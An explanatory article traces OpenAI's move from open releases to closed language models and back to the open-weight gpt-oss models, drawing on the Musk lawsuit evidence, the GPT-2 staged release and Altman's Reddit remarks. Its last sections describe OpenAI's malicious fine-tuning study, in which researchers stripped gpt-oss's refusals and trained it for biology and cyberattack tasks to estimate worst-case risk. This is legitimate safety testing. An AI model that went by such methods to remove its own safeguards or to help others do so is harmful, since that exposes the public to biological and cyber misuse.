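# Sam Altman's "wrong side of history" remark and OpenAI's return to open-weight models

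## How OpenAI came to keep its models closed, 2015 to 2024

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In its first years it gave away much of what it made, but from 2020 it sold access to its language models without releasing the models themselves. On 31 January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that anyone could download, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit that he personally thought the company had been on the wrong side of history on open source. That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first downloadable language models since 2019. It may have come to see the risks of releasing models differently, its competitive position may have changed, or both. To judge these explanations, one first needs to know why OpenAI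 had closed its models.

### Weights, and why nobody can take them back

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well. Whoever holds the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it, for instance by fine-tuning (training a finished model further), which can add skills or remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

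An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. In the strict sense, an open-source model also comes with whatever else outsiders need to study and rebuild it, such as the training code and training data. Altman and the press often use "open source" to mean open weights. A closed model stays on the developer's servers. Customers use it through an app or an API (application programming interface, which lets other software use the model), and the developer can watch for abuse and revoke access.

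A developer that releases a model's weights loses that power for good. It can publish a better version later, but it cannot delete the copies people already have. OpenAI (2024) gave an example in its comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that was collecting views on open model weights. OpenAI and Microsoft had caught state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and had disrupted their operations. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with OpenAI, and could often have removed the safeguards too. OpenAI also acknowledged the benefits of open weights, which let academics study a model's internals and let users adapt the model and run it on their own devices.

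### The 2016 email

On 20 November 2015, three weeks before the launch, Altman wrote to Musk that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of anything that might compromise the safety of humanity. OpenAI (2024) published the message in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. In public, the founders sounded more optimistic and praised open-sourcing AI in interviews.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, wrote to Musk in January 2016 that open-sourcing was no panacea and could be very dangerous. He linked to "Should AI Be Open?", an essay that the blogger Scott Alexander had published the month before. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, answered on 2 January. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists the exchange among the exhibits from a lawsuit that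 Musk later brought.

Sutskever took the essay to be about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI's abilities grow so quickly that people have little time to correct mistakes. On his reading, if that happened and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, a laboratory that published everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous, with enough hardware, to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever accepted this conclusion and wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

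Sutskever added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI (2024) quoted the email in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, its public answer to the lawsuit, but the quotation in the main text ended just before this remark.

The missing clause shows that openness served a competitive purpose when OpenAI was a small laboratory bidding against Google for researchers. But the email also helps OpenAI's case. Sutskever made the safety argument for closing more than four years before the company had a commercial product to protect, so it can hardly be an excuse invented later. The plan was not entirely secret either. In March 2016 Brockman drafted a reply to a fact checker at *Wired* saying that giving away research was best for now but might not be later.

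A purely competitive argument for closing soon followed. By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Tesla, told Musk that a laboratory too poor to compete with Google might only be helping Google "for free" by working in the open, since Google could copy any advance and apply it at scale. Musk passed this on to Sutskever and Brockman. Both arguments had therefore been made before the company had to decide what to do with a model that worried it.

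### GPT-2 and the staged release

That model was GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. On familiar subjects it produced a reasonable passage about half the time, which was remarkable then.

OpenAI published a much smaller version of the model and withheld the full weights, the dataset and the training code. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive or faked social media posts. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work, but said the delay would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to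 do.

Over the next nine months OpenAI released the model in steps.

| Date (2019) | Largest version released | OpenAI's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters (first given as 117 million) | Full model too open to misuse |
| May | 355 million (first given as 345 million) | Many others could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | Research with partners on misuse and benefits |
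| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse; small step up from August |

Some of the research gave reasons against release. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) described a study in which Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University showed people news articles written with GPT-2. In one group 72% judged the articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. (A human had picked out the better samples, as a propagandist would.) Software for detecting machine-written text had an accuracy in the low to mid 90% range, and OpenAI thought a working system might need 99.9% or more. One reason in favour of release was that OpenAI had by then spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

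By November, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had also shown that GPT-2 could be misused, by fine-tuning it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI still released the full weights and gave its reasons in *GPT-2 1.5B release* (2019). Readers had rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI also said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and that motivated people could build such a model without its help.

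This argument is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with publicly available models and tools. That is a sensible way to assess the last step, from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters. But the evidence on misuse is weaker than it sounds, because a developer that has released a model's weights cannot see what most people do with them. OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of all threats.

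Competition explains little of the GPT-2 episode. OpenAI announced a profit-making arm in March 2019, while the episode was under way, but a company protecting a commercial asset would not have given it away that November.

### GPT-3 goes behind a service

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI never released its weights. On 11 June 2020 it opened an API instead, at first to selected testers. In the launch post, *OpenAI API* (2020), Brockman, Mira Murati and Peter Welinder gave three reasons for not open-sourcing the models. Selling access would help pay for research, safety and policy work. The models were so expensive to run that hardly anyone except larger companies could have benefited from them. OpenAI could also respond to misuse of the API, whereas with an open model "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications".

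GPT-3's size explains why a small business would want to rent it from OpenAI, but not why a university with the right hardware should be unable to download it, since OpenAI could have offered both. Revenue is a real reason for withholding the weights, because a rival that had them could sell the same service without having paid for the training. Misuse is another, and OpenAI acted on that concern. It reviewed each application before it could go live, looked hardest at those that let users generate unlimited free text, and promised to cut off customers who used the model for harassment, deception or spam. When OpenAI explained the decision to the US government in 2024, it quoted its reasons about money and misuse but left out the one about size.

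In September 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that it had also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, its main investor, for use in Microsoft's own products. Musk publicly complained that this looked like the opposite of open. In October Altman wrote to him privately that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind" without many billions of dollars, and that Microsoft was the way to get them with the least compromise. He was defending the licence, not the decision to withhold the weights, but the two are hard to separate because Microsoft would probably have had little use for a licence if anyone could have downloaded the model.

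OpenAI still released the weights of CLIP, which matches images with descriptions, and Whisper, which transcribes speech, and it described both as state-of-the-art. The models it kept closed were mainly its language models, which it considered the most open to misuse and also expected to be its main source of revenue. Since it had both a safety reason and a commercial reason to close the same models, its motives are hard to infer from its releases alone.

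### What the leaders wrote in private in 2022

Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024, alleging that its leaders had abandoned the nonprofit mission he had funded. The lawsuit made public some internal messages that help explain how OpenAI came to keep its models closed.

On 1 October 2022 Altman wrote to the board about open-source strategy. He wanted OpenAI to create and release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, and to do so soon, "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI had won a large following among developers by openly releasing the image generator Stable Diffusion that August. Altman wrote that releasing such a model would help discourage others from releasing similarly powerful ones, and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The developer and blogger Simon Willison reprinted the passage in July 2026 and credits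 it to the evidence in the case (Willison 2026).

Text messages from the same year show that his colleagues were thinking along similar lines but did not fully agree. Heath (2026) reports them in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, which draws on thousands of pages of unsealed evidence. Sutskever worried that OpenAI was treating open source as a side show and was not going far enough "to really hurt stability". Murati saw a missed chance to set standards for a fast-growing group of developers. She wanted to bring the technology to as many people as possible, and hoped this would also preserve OpenAI's lead and reduce competition. But she wrote that rushing a model out within weeks, whatever it took, because Stability was about to release a similar one was "not in line at all with my motivations".

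Altman's passage doesn't mention risk, and the benefit he names is that rivals would find it harder to compete. Two years earlier, OpenAI had said it felt safer to keep models of this class behind a service, because nobody could adjust access to an open one. Two years of watching customers may have reassured the company, or Altman may have thought that someone else would release an equivalent model anyway, so OpenAI's own would add little danger. Both explanations are plausible, and the "extensive discussions" he mentions to the board may have covered them.

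Commercial interest can also favour releasing a model's weights. A company with a stronger model to sell can give away a weaker one, which takes part of the market that a newcomer would need. So a later decision to release weights is not by itself evidence that OpenAI had changed its mind about the danger. Nothing came of the 2022 proposal for almost three years.

Both sides raised the history of openness at the 2026 trial. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reported that one of Musk's lawyers, Steven Molo, told the jury that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves while failing to open-source the technology. OpenAI's lawyer confronted Musk with his "Yup". According to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI* (2026), he also asked whether Musk's own AI company, xAI, had open-sourced its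 advanced models. "No, but it will," Musk said. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) noted that the verdict therefore did not address the merits of the complaint.

### GPT-4 and the case for closure in 2024

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld technical details as well as the model's weights. It had published parameter counts for GPT-2 and GPT-3, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted the model's size, hardware, computing budget, dataset and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". OpenAI planned to share further details with outside parties who could advise on how to weigh those two considerations against the scientific value of openness.

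Sutskever, who had made the safety argument in 2016, told James Vincent of The Verge that month that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work openly in its early years, because it made no sense to open-source something that would one day be extremely powerful. Asked about GPT-4, he said that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition for keeping it closed, though he expected that to change.

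Sutskever's 2016 argument was that somebody else might build advanced AI carelessly. Keeping training methods secret shuts out both careless laboratories and those that are merely competitors. Someone who believes that OpenAI is more careful than its rivals will therefore see protecting its lead as a safety measure, and may not experience safety and competition as separate motives. An outsider who doubts that OpenAI is more careful has no reason to agree. The argument also applies better to training methods than to GPT-3-class weights, which Altman was ready to release in 2022.

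OpenAI's comment to the US government in March 2024 is the fullest statement of its position from these years, and it makes catastrophic risk an unlikely explanation for keeping GPT-4 closed. OpenAI had by then adopted its Preparedness Framework, a policy for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding what it may release. The policy barred it from deploying a model rated "High" or "Critical" in risk unless safeguards brought the rating down to "Medium". By OpenAI's account, none of its models came close to either rating. A study of whether GPT-4 could help someone create a biological threat had found no significant marginal risk. OpenAI wrote that the loss of safeguards in an open release had "limited consequences" for the time being, since its most capable models did not rate as especially risky.

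The remaining safety concern was everyday misuse, such as that by the state-backed hackers. This is a real reason to prefer a service the company can shut off, but it had also applied to GPT-2, and OpenAI had eventually judged the added risk small enough to accept. The large difference between 2019 and 2024 was that OpenAI now had a business built on its language models and competitors trying to catch up. Safety almost fully explains the delay of GPT-2. For GPT-3, the need for money was also a reason, and for GPT-4, safety looks like the lesser motive, as Sutskever had said.

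In the comment, OpenAI called open weights one of two useful ways of distributing AI. It said that before releasing a model's weights, a developer should test the model by modifying it as a malicious user might, including by fine-tuning. By then, OpenAI had gone more than four years without releasing the weights of a new language model.

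## What Altman said in January 2025 and what followed

### DeepSeek R1

Ten months later, on 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek gave away R1, a model that rivalled the best OpenAI was selling. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of working before it answers and can catch its own mistakes on the way. OpenAI had introduced the first well-known reasoning model, o1, the previous September, but it hid o1's full working from users and published little about how it had trained the model.

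DeepSeek described its method in a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers gave an existing language model problems whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics and coding tasks. The model attempted each problem 16 times, and each attempt scored points for a correct final answer and for setting out its working in the required format. Training then adjusted the model's weights to make attempts that scored above the average of the 16 more likely. Without being shown how to reason, the model began to write longer answers and go back over doubtful steps. On AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This first version, R1-Zero, gave answers that were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from the original model, fine-tuned it on thousands of more readable examples,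 and then alternated between similar trial-and-error training and more fine-tuning.

DeepSeek (2025) claimed in its release note that R1 performed on a par with OpenAI's o1 in mathematics, code and reasoning. It published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the model, and it explicitly allowed distillation, the training of other models on R1's outputs. DeepSeek had used distillation itself to make six smaller models, which it also released, and it rated the two largest as equal to o1-mini. It called R1 "fully open-source" but did not release the training data, so R1 is strictly an open-weight model.

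A week later, on 27 January, the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17% of its value, roughly $600 billion. DeepSeek said it had developed its new language model in two months for under $6 million. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, put that at 3% to 5% of the reported cost of o1. DeepSeek's free app had also overtaken ChatGPT on Apple's App Store. Investors feared that if good models could be that cheap, AI companies might need far fewer chips than expected. But the $6 million covered only the computing time for one training run. Windows Central's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI has been on "the wrong side of history"* (2025) cited a report that DeepSeek had spent up to $1.6 billion in all.

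OpenAI made its money by selling access to models like o1, and with R1 anyone could download a similar model. R1 also weakened the safety argument for keeping models closed, because people who wanted to misuse a strong reasoning model no longer needed one of OpenAI's. Because R1 changed OpenAI's competitive position and the marginal risk of a release at the same time, the timing of what Altman said next cannot show which mattered more to him.

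On the evening of the crash, Altman wrote on X that R1 was "an impressive model" and that a new competitor was "legit invigorating", and promised to bring some releases forward, according to The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*. Two days later, an OpenAI spokesperson said in Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025) that the company was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models, a practice its terms of service forbid. If it had, keeping the weights secret had not stopped a competitor from learning from the models' answers.

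### The Reddit session

On Friday 31 January, six people from OpenAI spent an hour answering questions on Reddit: Altman, research chief Mark Chen, product chief Kevin Weil, and Srinivas Narayanan, Michelle Pokrass and Hongyu Ren from the engineering and research teams. OpenAI had billed the session as a discussion of o3-mini, a small reasoning model it released that day, and the future of AI. The session drew about 2,000 comments, according to Vice's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says They've 'Been on the Wrong Side'* (2025).

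A user named lolzinventor asked Altman, "Would you consider releasing some model weights, and publishing some research?" *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on "The Wrong Side of History"* (Sherrer, 2025) quotes his reply: "yes, we are discussing". He added, "i personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here", and wrote that OpenAI needed "to figure out a different open source strategy". But he also wrote that "not everyone at openai shares this view" and that the matter was not the company's top priority at the time.

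Weil added that OpenAI had released models before and was "def considering doing more of it", but had made no final decisions. When another user asked about open-sourcing models that were no longer state of the art, Weil said "we'll definitely think about doing more of this", Tangermann reported in *Sam Altman Regrets Ditching Open Source*. That would have been a small concession, since an outdated model brings in little money and adds little risk. OpenAI later went further and built a new model for release.

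Altman was more direct about competition. When a user asked how DeepSeek had changed OpenAI's plans, he called R1 "a very good model" and said OpenAI would produce better ones, but "we will maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years". When another user asked whether OpenAI would show its models' reasoning, he promised a much more detailed version soon and wrote "credit to r1 for updating us". In that reply, he credited DeepSeek with changing OpenAI's mind about showing users the reasoning, not about releasing weights.

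### Did OpenAI admit a mistake?

Many people read the reply as an admission that OpenAI had been wrong to close its models. This reading has some merit, because Altman ran the company, was judging the past, and included himself in the "we".

Altman was speaking for himself, and he gave no reason for his view. Vice wrote that OpenAI's thinking was still "under wraps". Altman did not take back the reasons about money and misuse that OpenAI had repeated to the US government in 2024, and he did not say that GPT-3 or GPT-4 should have been open. His "here" is also vague, because the user had asked about both weights and research. Someone could regret OpenAI's secrecy about its research and still think it right to withhold the weights.

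The phrase "the wrong side of history" is also ambiguous. People often use it for those who resisted a just cause. In that sense, Altman was admitting that OpenAI had done wrong by promising to share its technology and then keeping it for paying customers. The phrase can also describe a company that bet against the direction of its industry, as the makers of photographic film did. In that sense, OpenAI's mistake was expecting the models that mattered to stay closed.

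The rest of the reply fits the second meaning better. Someone who has recognised a wrong usually wants to put it right soon, but Altman said that other things came first. He thought OpenAI needed a different "strategy", which is how people talk about a plan that has stopped working. His remark about the shrinking lead, made in the same hour, also supports this reading. The evidence is suggestive at most, because he was typing quick answers to strangers and may not have had either meaning clearly in mind.

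Neither meaning implies that the earlier safety worries were mistaken. Altman could have believed, without contradiction, that keeping GPT-3 closed was prudent in 2020 and that the same caution achieved much less once anyone could download R1.

Little of this appeared in the headlines. The headline of Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP, turned a personal opinion about the past into a statement about the company's present, although the text quoted him correctly. Tangermann's headline described Altman as regretting the end of open source, a feeling he had not expressed. TechCrunch's report, at least as excerpted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman*, combined his answers about open source and DeepSeek in one quotation, as if he had offered the second to explain the first. Windows Central wrote of a "dire need" for a new strategy,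 which is hard to reconcile with a low priority, but its headline included two of the three qualifications.

In August, Goldman (2025) used the phrase to explain the company's motive, writing in the headline of *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that OpenAI had released the model "so it can stop being on the 'wrong side of history'".

### The March announcement

Two months later, on 31 March, Altman announced on X that OpenAI would release an open-weight language model with reasoning abilities "in the coming months". TMTPost's *Sam Altman Announces OpenAI's First Open-Weight AI Model in Years* (2025) quoted him as saying that OpenAI had been thinking about this for a long time, but "other priorities took precedence", and "Now it feels important to do."

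Altman again didn't explain why releasing an open model felt important now, but OpenAI had been thinking about it for a long time. He had proposed an open model to the board in October 2022. A year later, while moving to the Allen Institute for AI, the researcher Nathan Lambert heard of substantial discussions inside OpenAI about returning to open releases, he recalled in *Some thoughts on OpenAI returning to open releases* (Lambert, 2025). OpenAI therefore had the idea before R1, though R1 may well have made it more urgent.

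Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, gave the fullest official reason, saying that developers, businesses and governments had asked for an open-weight model. Some wanted to fine-tune it for specialised tasks, and others wanted to run it on their own premises instead of OpenAI's servers or keep full control of their data. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to launch its first 'open-weights' model since 2019* (2025) reported that OpenAI had posted a form asking developers which open models they had used and what they wanted from a new one.

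Industry insiders quoted in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source* (Goldman, 2025) thought DeepSeek was only part of the explanation. None of those quoted on OpenAI's motives worked there, so they were inferring them from the state of the market. Naveen Rao, a vice president at the data company Databricks, argued that value was shifting from the models themselves to the systems that companies build around them. A bank may refuse to let customer data leave its own computers, and a manufacturer may want AI in factory machines with no internet connection. OpenAI had nothing to sell them, and Rao said it would lose influence and goodwill if it ignored developers who preferred open models. Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester Research, said that an open model would let OpenAI handle an existing customer's whole project, from the cloud down to a laptop or a robot, without using another company's model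 for part of it. Google already sold its closed Gemini models while giving away a smaller family, Gemma.

Rao also saw competition with Meta, whose Llama models were the leading open-weight family in the West. Meta's licence did not cover services with more than 700 million monthly users, a condition that seemed aimed at companies like OpenAI. Altman promised not to do "anything silly" like setting such a limit.

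These motives are all commercial, and they fit the narrowing lead that Altman had described on Reddit. Customers who wanted the best model had to accept OpenAI's terms when it was far ahead, but once good alternatives were available to download, those who disliked the terms could go elsewhere. Commercial motives also limit what a company will give away. Rao expected OpenAI to choose a model that was big, but not so big that it would compete with the company's paid products.

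OpenAI also continued to argue for closed models. On the day of the announcement, Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote that the United States needed a balance of open and closed models to prevail over China. He argued that open models would spread democratic principles among the world's developers, while closed ones would protect America's advantage and prevent misuse. Rao called this "talking out of both sides". The criticism is a little harsh, because a company can consistently release a weaker model and withhold a stronger one. But Lehane did not say how strong a model would have to be before OpenAI kept it closed.

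OpenAI intended to settle the question by testing the planned model. Altman said it would evaluate the model under its Preparedness Framework, as it would any other, and do extra work "given that we know this model will be modified post-release". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is planning on launching its first open-weight model in years* (2025) reprinted posts about this extra work by Johannes Heidecke, who worked on safety at OpenAI. He said his team was paying particular attention to "adversarial fine-tuning", which is meant to make a model harmful. He also said that outside experts would take part in the testing and that OpenAI would "not release models we believe pose catastrophic risks".

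OpenAI had recommended this kind of testing in its 2024 comment to the US government, so its stated view of the danger had changed very little. But it now intended to test one of its own language models this way.

### Two delays

Altman repeated the promise that spring at the TED conference and before a US Senate committee, according to ASCII.jp (2025). OpenAI was aiming for a release by the end of June, but on 10 June he postponed it until later in the summer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is delaying its next model* (2025) quotes him as saying that the research team "did something unexpected and quite amazing" that needed more time. He did not say what it was or mention safety.

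The second delay was different. On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, Altman wrote that OpenAI needed "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" and did not know how long this would take. He trusted that people would build great things with the model, but "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quoted him. Aidan Clark, who led the project, called the model phenomenal but said that OpenAI set a high bar for an open release. "This one can't be deprecated," he wrote in a post that appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). (To deprecate a model is to retire it.)

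Altman did not say whether a test had turned up something worrying or the team hadn't finished. ActuIA pointed out that extra time could also help OpenAI position its model against other open reasoning models, such as Magistral from the French company Mistral. That is possible, though the public had no way to check. The safety explanation is at least as plausible, because a company loses credibility when it cancels a launch a week ahead and offers no new date, and Altman had promised in March to do extra safety work.

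In July 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI would spend a few more weeks testing its open-weight model because published weights can't be recalled. "This is new for us," he added. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and could have stopped after any of them, but now it planned to publish a far more capable model all at once. The company had already given the same reason in 2020 for not releasing GPT-3's weights at all.

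## The gpt-oss release and the test of its worst-case risks

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, a little over three weeks after Altman postponed the launch for more safety tests. Both are text-only reasoning models. Their Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell them and, unlike Meta's licence, has no cap on users.

### What OpenAI gave away and what it kept

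The larger model has 116.8 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token (a word or part of a word), according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Each of its 36 layers contains 128 small networks called experts, and a router selects four of them for every token. This design, called a mixture of experts, reduces the computation needed to run a large model. OpenAI also compressed most of the weights to about four bits each, so the model fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model has 20.9 billion parameters, uses 3.6 billion for each token and needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop has. Altman had proposed this kind of model to the board in 2022, though the one OpenAI released is far more capable.

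OpenAI compared the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, with o4-mini, a small reasoning model it was then selling. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reported that gpt-oss-120b matched or beat o4-mini at competitive programming, general problem solving and tool use, and did better on competition mathematics and health questions. The model card made the more modest claim that gpt-oss-120b "approaches" o4-mini's accuracy. Without web access, gpt-oss-120b did worse on a set of short factual questions, answering 17% correctly and 78% wrongly, against 23% and 75% for o4-mini. OpenAI said it expected this because smaller models know less about the world.

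OpenAI did not disclose most of the details of how it trained the models. It said the training text contained trillions of tokens, mostly in English, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, but it did not publish the text. It described its training methods mainly as similar to those used for o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI accurately called the models "open-weight" rather than open-source.

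OpenAI also kept its strongest models closed. The AI Frontiers essay *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) noted that OpenAI had approved gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than closed models such as GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days after gpt-oss. The timing also made commercial sense, because OpenAI was about to start selling a better product.

OpenAI justified the release mainly as a way to give more people access to AI. It repeated Lightcap's point from March that some customers wanted to run models on their own machines, and added that smaller organisations and emerging markets could use AI they might not otherwise afford. It said researchers could study the models' reasoning, which it had deliberately not trained to look acceptable, so that the reasoning would remain useful for spotting misbehaviour. It also said that open models made in the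 United States would help "expand democratic AI rails". OpenAI recommended its paid API to customers who wanted images, built-in tools and easy integration. It did not say that its earlier caution had been a mistake.

### The two questions in the safety case

OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning could undo that. Other developers of open models had estimated harm by reporting how often the finished model refused. In OpenAI's own study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) wrote that this method has a key flaw, since determined attackers will modify the model.

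OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity capability, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). A model rates High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get otherwise. The framework requires strong safeguards for a High model, and users can remove those from open weights, so OpenAI could hardly have released gpt-oss with that rating.

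The ordinary gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in any of the three categories. OpenAI then asked whether an attacker could train the model to reach High in biology or cybersecurity (absolute risk), and whether its release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology (marginal risk). OpenAI left self-improvement out of the attack test because gpt-oss was not close to High in that category and a little extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

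### OpenAI plays the attacker

Wallace and colleagues called their method malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. This budget was generous, since the 2.1 million chip-hours OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b would also cost a seven-figure sum at ordinary rental prices. The researchers then played the attacker, using OpenAI's most effective training methods.

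OpenAI first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, and found that it could do this without damaging the model's other abilities. For biology, it trained the model further on specialist material and on searching the web. For cybersecurity, it used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find hidden text. OpenAI described the process only in outline and did not release the altered models.

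The researchers mainly compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a stronger closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. If the altered gpt-oss scored below o3, it should be below High as well. To assess marginal risk, they compared it with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: an updated DeepSeek R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

The extra training raised the biology scores substantially, mostly because the model no longer refused and could search the web. The results of OpenAI's main biology tests are below.

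| Test | What the model had to do | Experts' score | Altered gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Answer long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts; level with other open models |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 63% for a strong individual; 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two; one point above o3 |
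| ProtocolQA | Find errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts and o3; slightly above R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3; clearly above other open models |

For the tacit knowledge test, the study used a near-final version of gpt-oss. OpenAI's model card, which covers the release version, also ranks o3 first on that test.

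SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on these, although according to the model card, SecureBio found gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough overall. The claim that the altered model stayed below o3 therefore holds for most of OpenAI's own tests, but SecureBio's scores support it less strongly.

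The cybersecurity results were clearer. On professional-level challenges the altered model scored three percentage points below o3, and the training had made little difference. OpenAI also built five simulated networks in which a model had to carry out an attack from start to finish, and without hints every model scored zero. The models wasted time on slow commands, misused their tools and abandoned promising approaches, but rarely failed because they lacked hacking knowledge. Practice on hacking puzzles did not fix these problems. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws could perhaps make that many attempts, but doing so against a live system would probably attract attention.

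OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the results and concluded that the altered model had not reached High in either field.

The assessment of gpt-oss's marginal risk depended partly on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1, and on SecureBio's tests the altered gpt-oss scored roughly three to five points higher than R1 with web access. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during testing. After adding them to its own comparisons, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. On most tests, at least one open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released.

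The altered gpt-oss was still generally the most capable open model in the study, and Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add a small amount of biological capability. They had not given the Chinese models the same extra training, so the real gap was probably smaller than the measured one.

The study also had a discouraging result for one safeguard, the filtering of training data. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the training text and cut several biology datasets by about half. In principle, this should be harder to undo than a trained refusal, because an attacker has to teach the model what it never learned. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, for which OpenAI had not made the same cuts. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compared this failure with other experiments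 in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks. They suggested that the details of the filtering matter, and model cards often omit them.

### What the outside reviewers could check

Before the release, OpenAI showed a draft of the study and unpublished details of its training data to three outside reviewers: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent.

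Many of the changes concerned laboratory troubleshooting. METR (2025) explained that o3 had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests and fell short only on ProtocolQA. That made ProtocolQA especially important for deciding whether a model counted as High. On the reviewers' advice, OpenAI fixed a version of the test that had overestimated performance and gave the altered model more practice at finding errors in procedures. It also added TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures came from scientists' own laboratory work and were not available online. These changes made the test harder to dismiss, because the model still fell short after OpenAI had trained it in the skill it lacked.

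OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations and gave its reasons in the model card:

- One was to let the model make several attempts and keep the best, across all the tests. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little more from the rest.
- Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test measured something the others missed.
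- The third was to estimate how much an open model could add by answering where closed models refuse. OpenAI said that closed models rarely refused the mostly harmless questions in its tests, so the exercise would reveal little about real malicious tasks.

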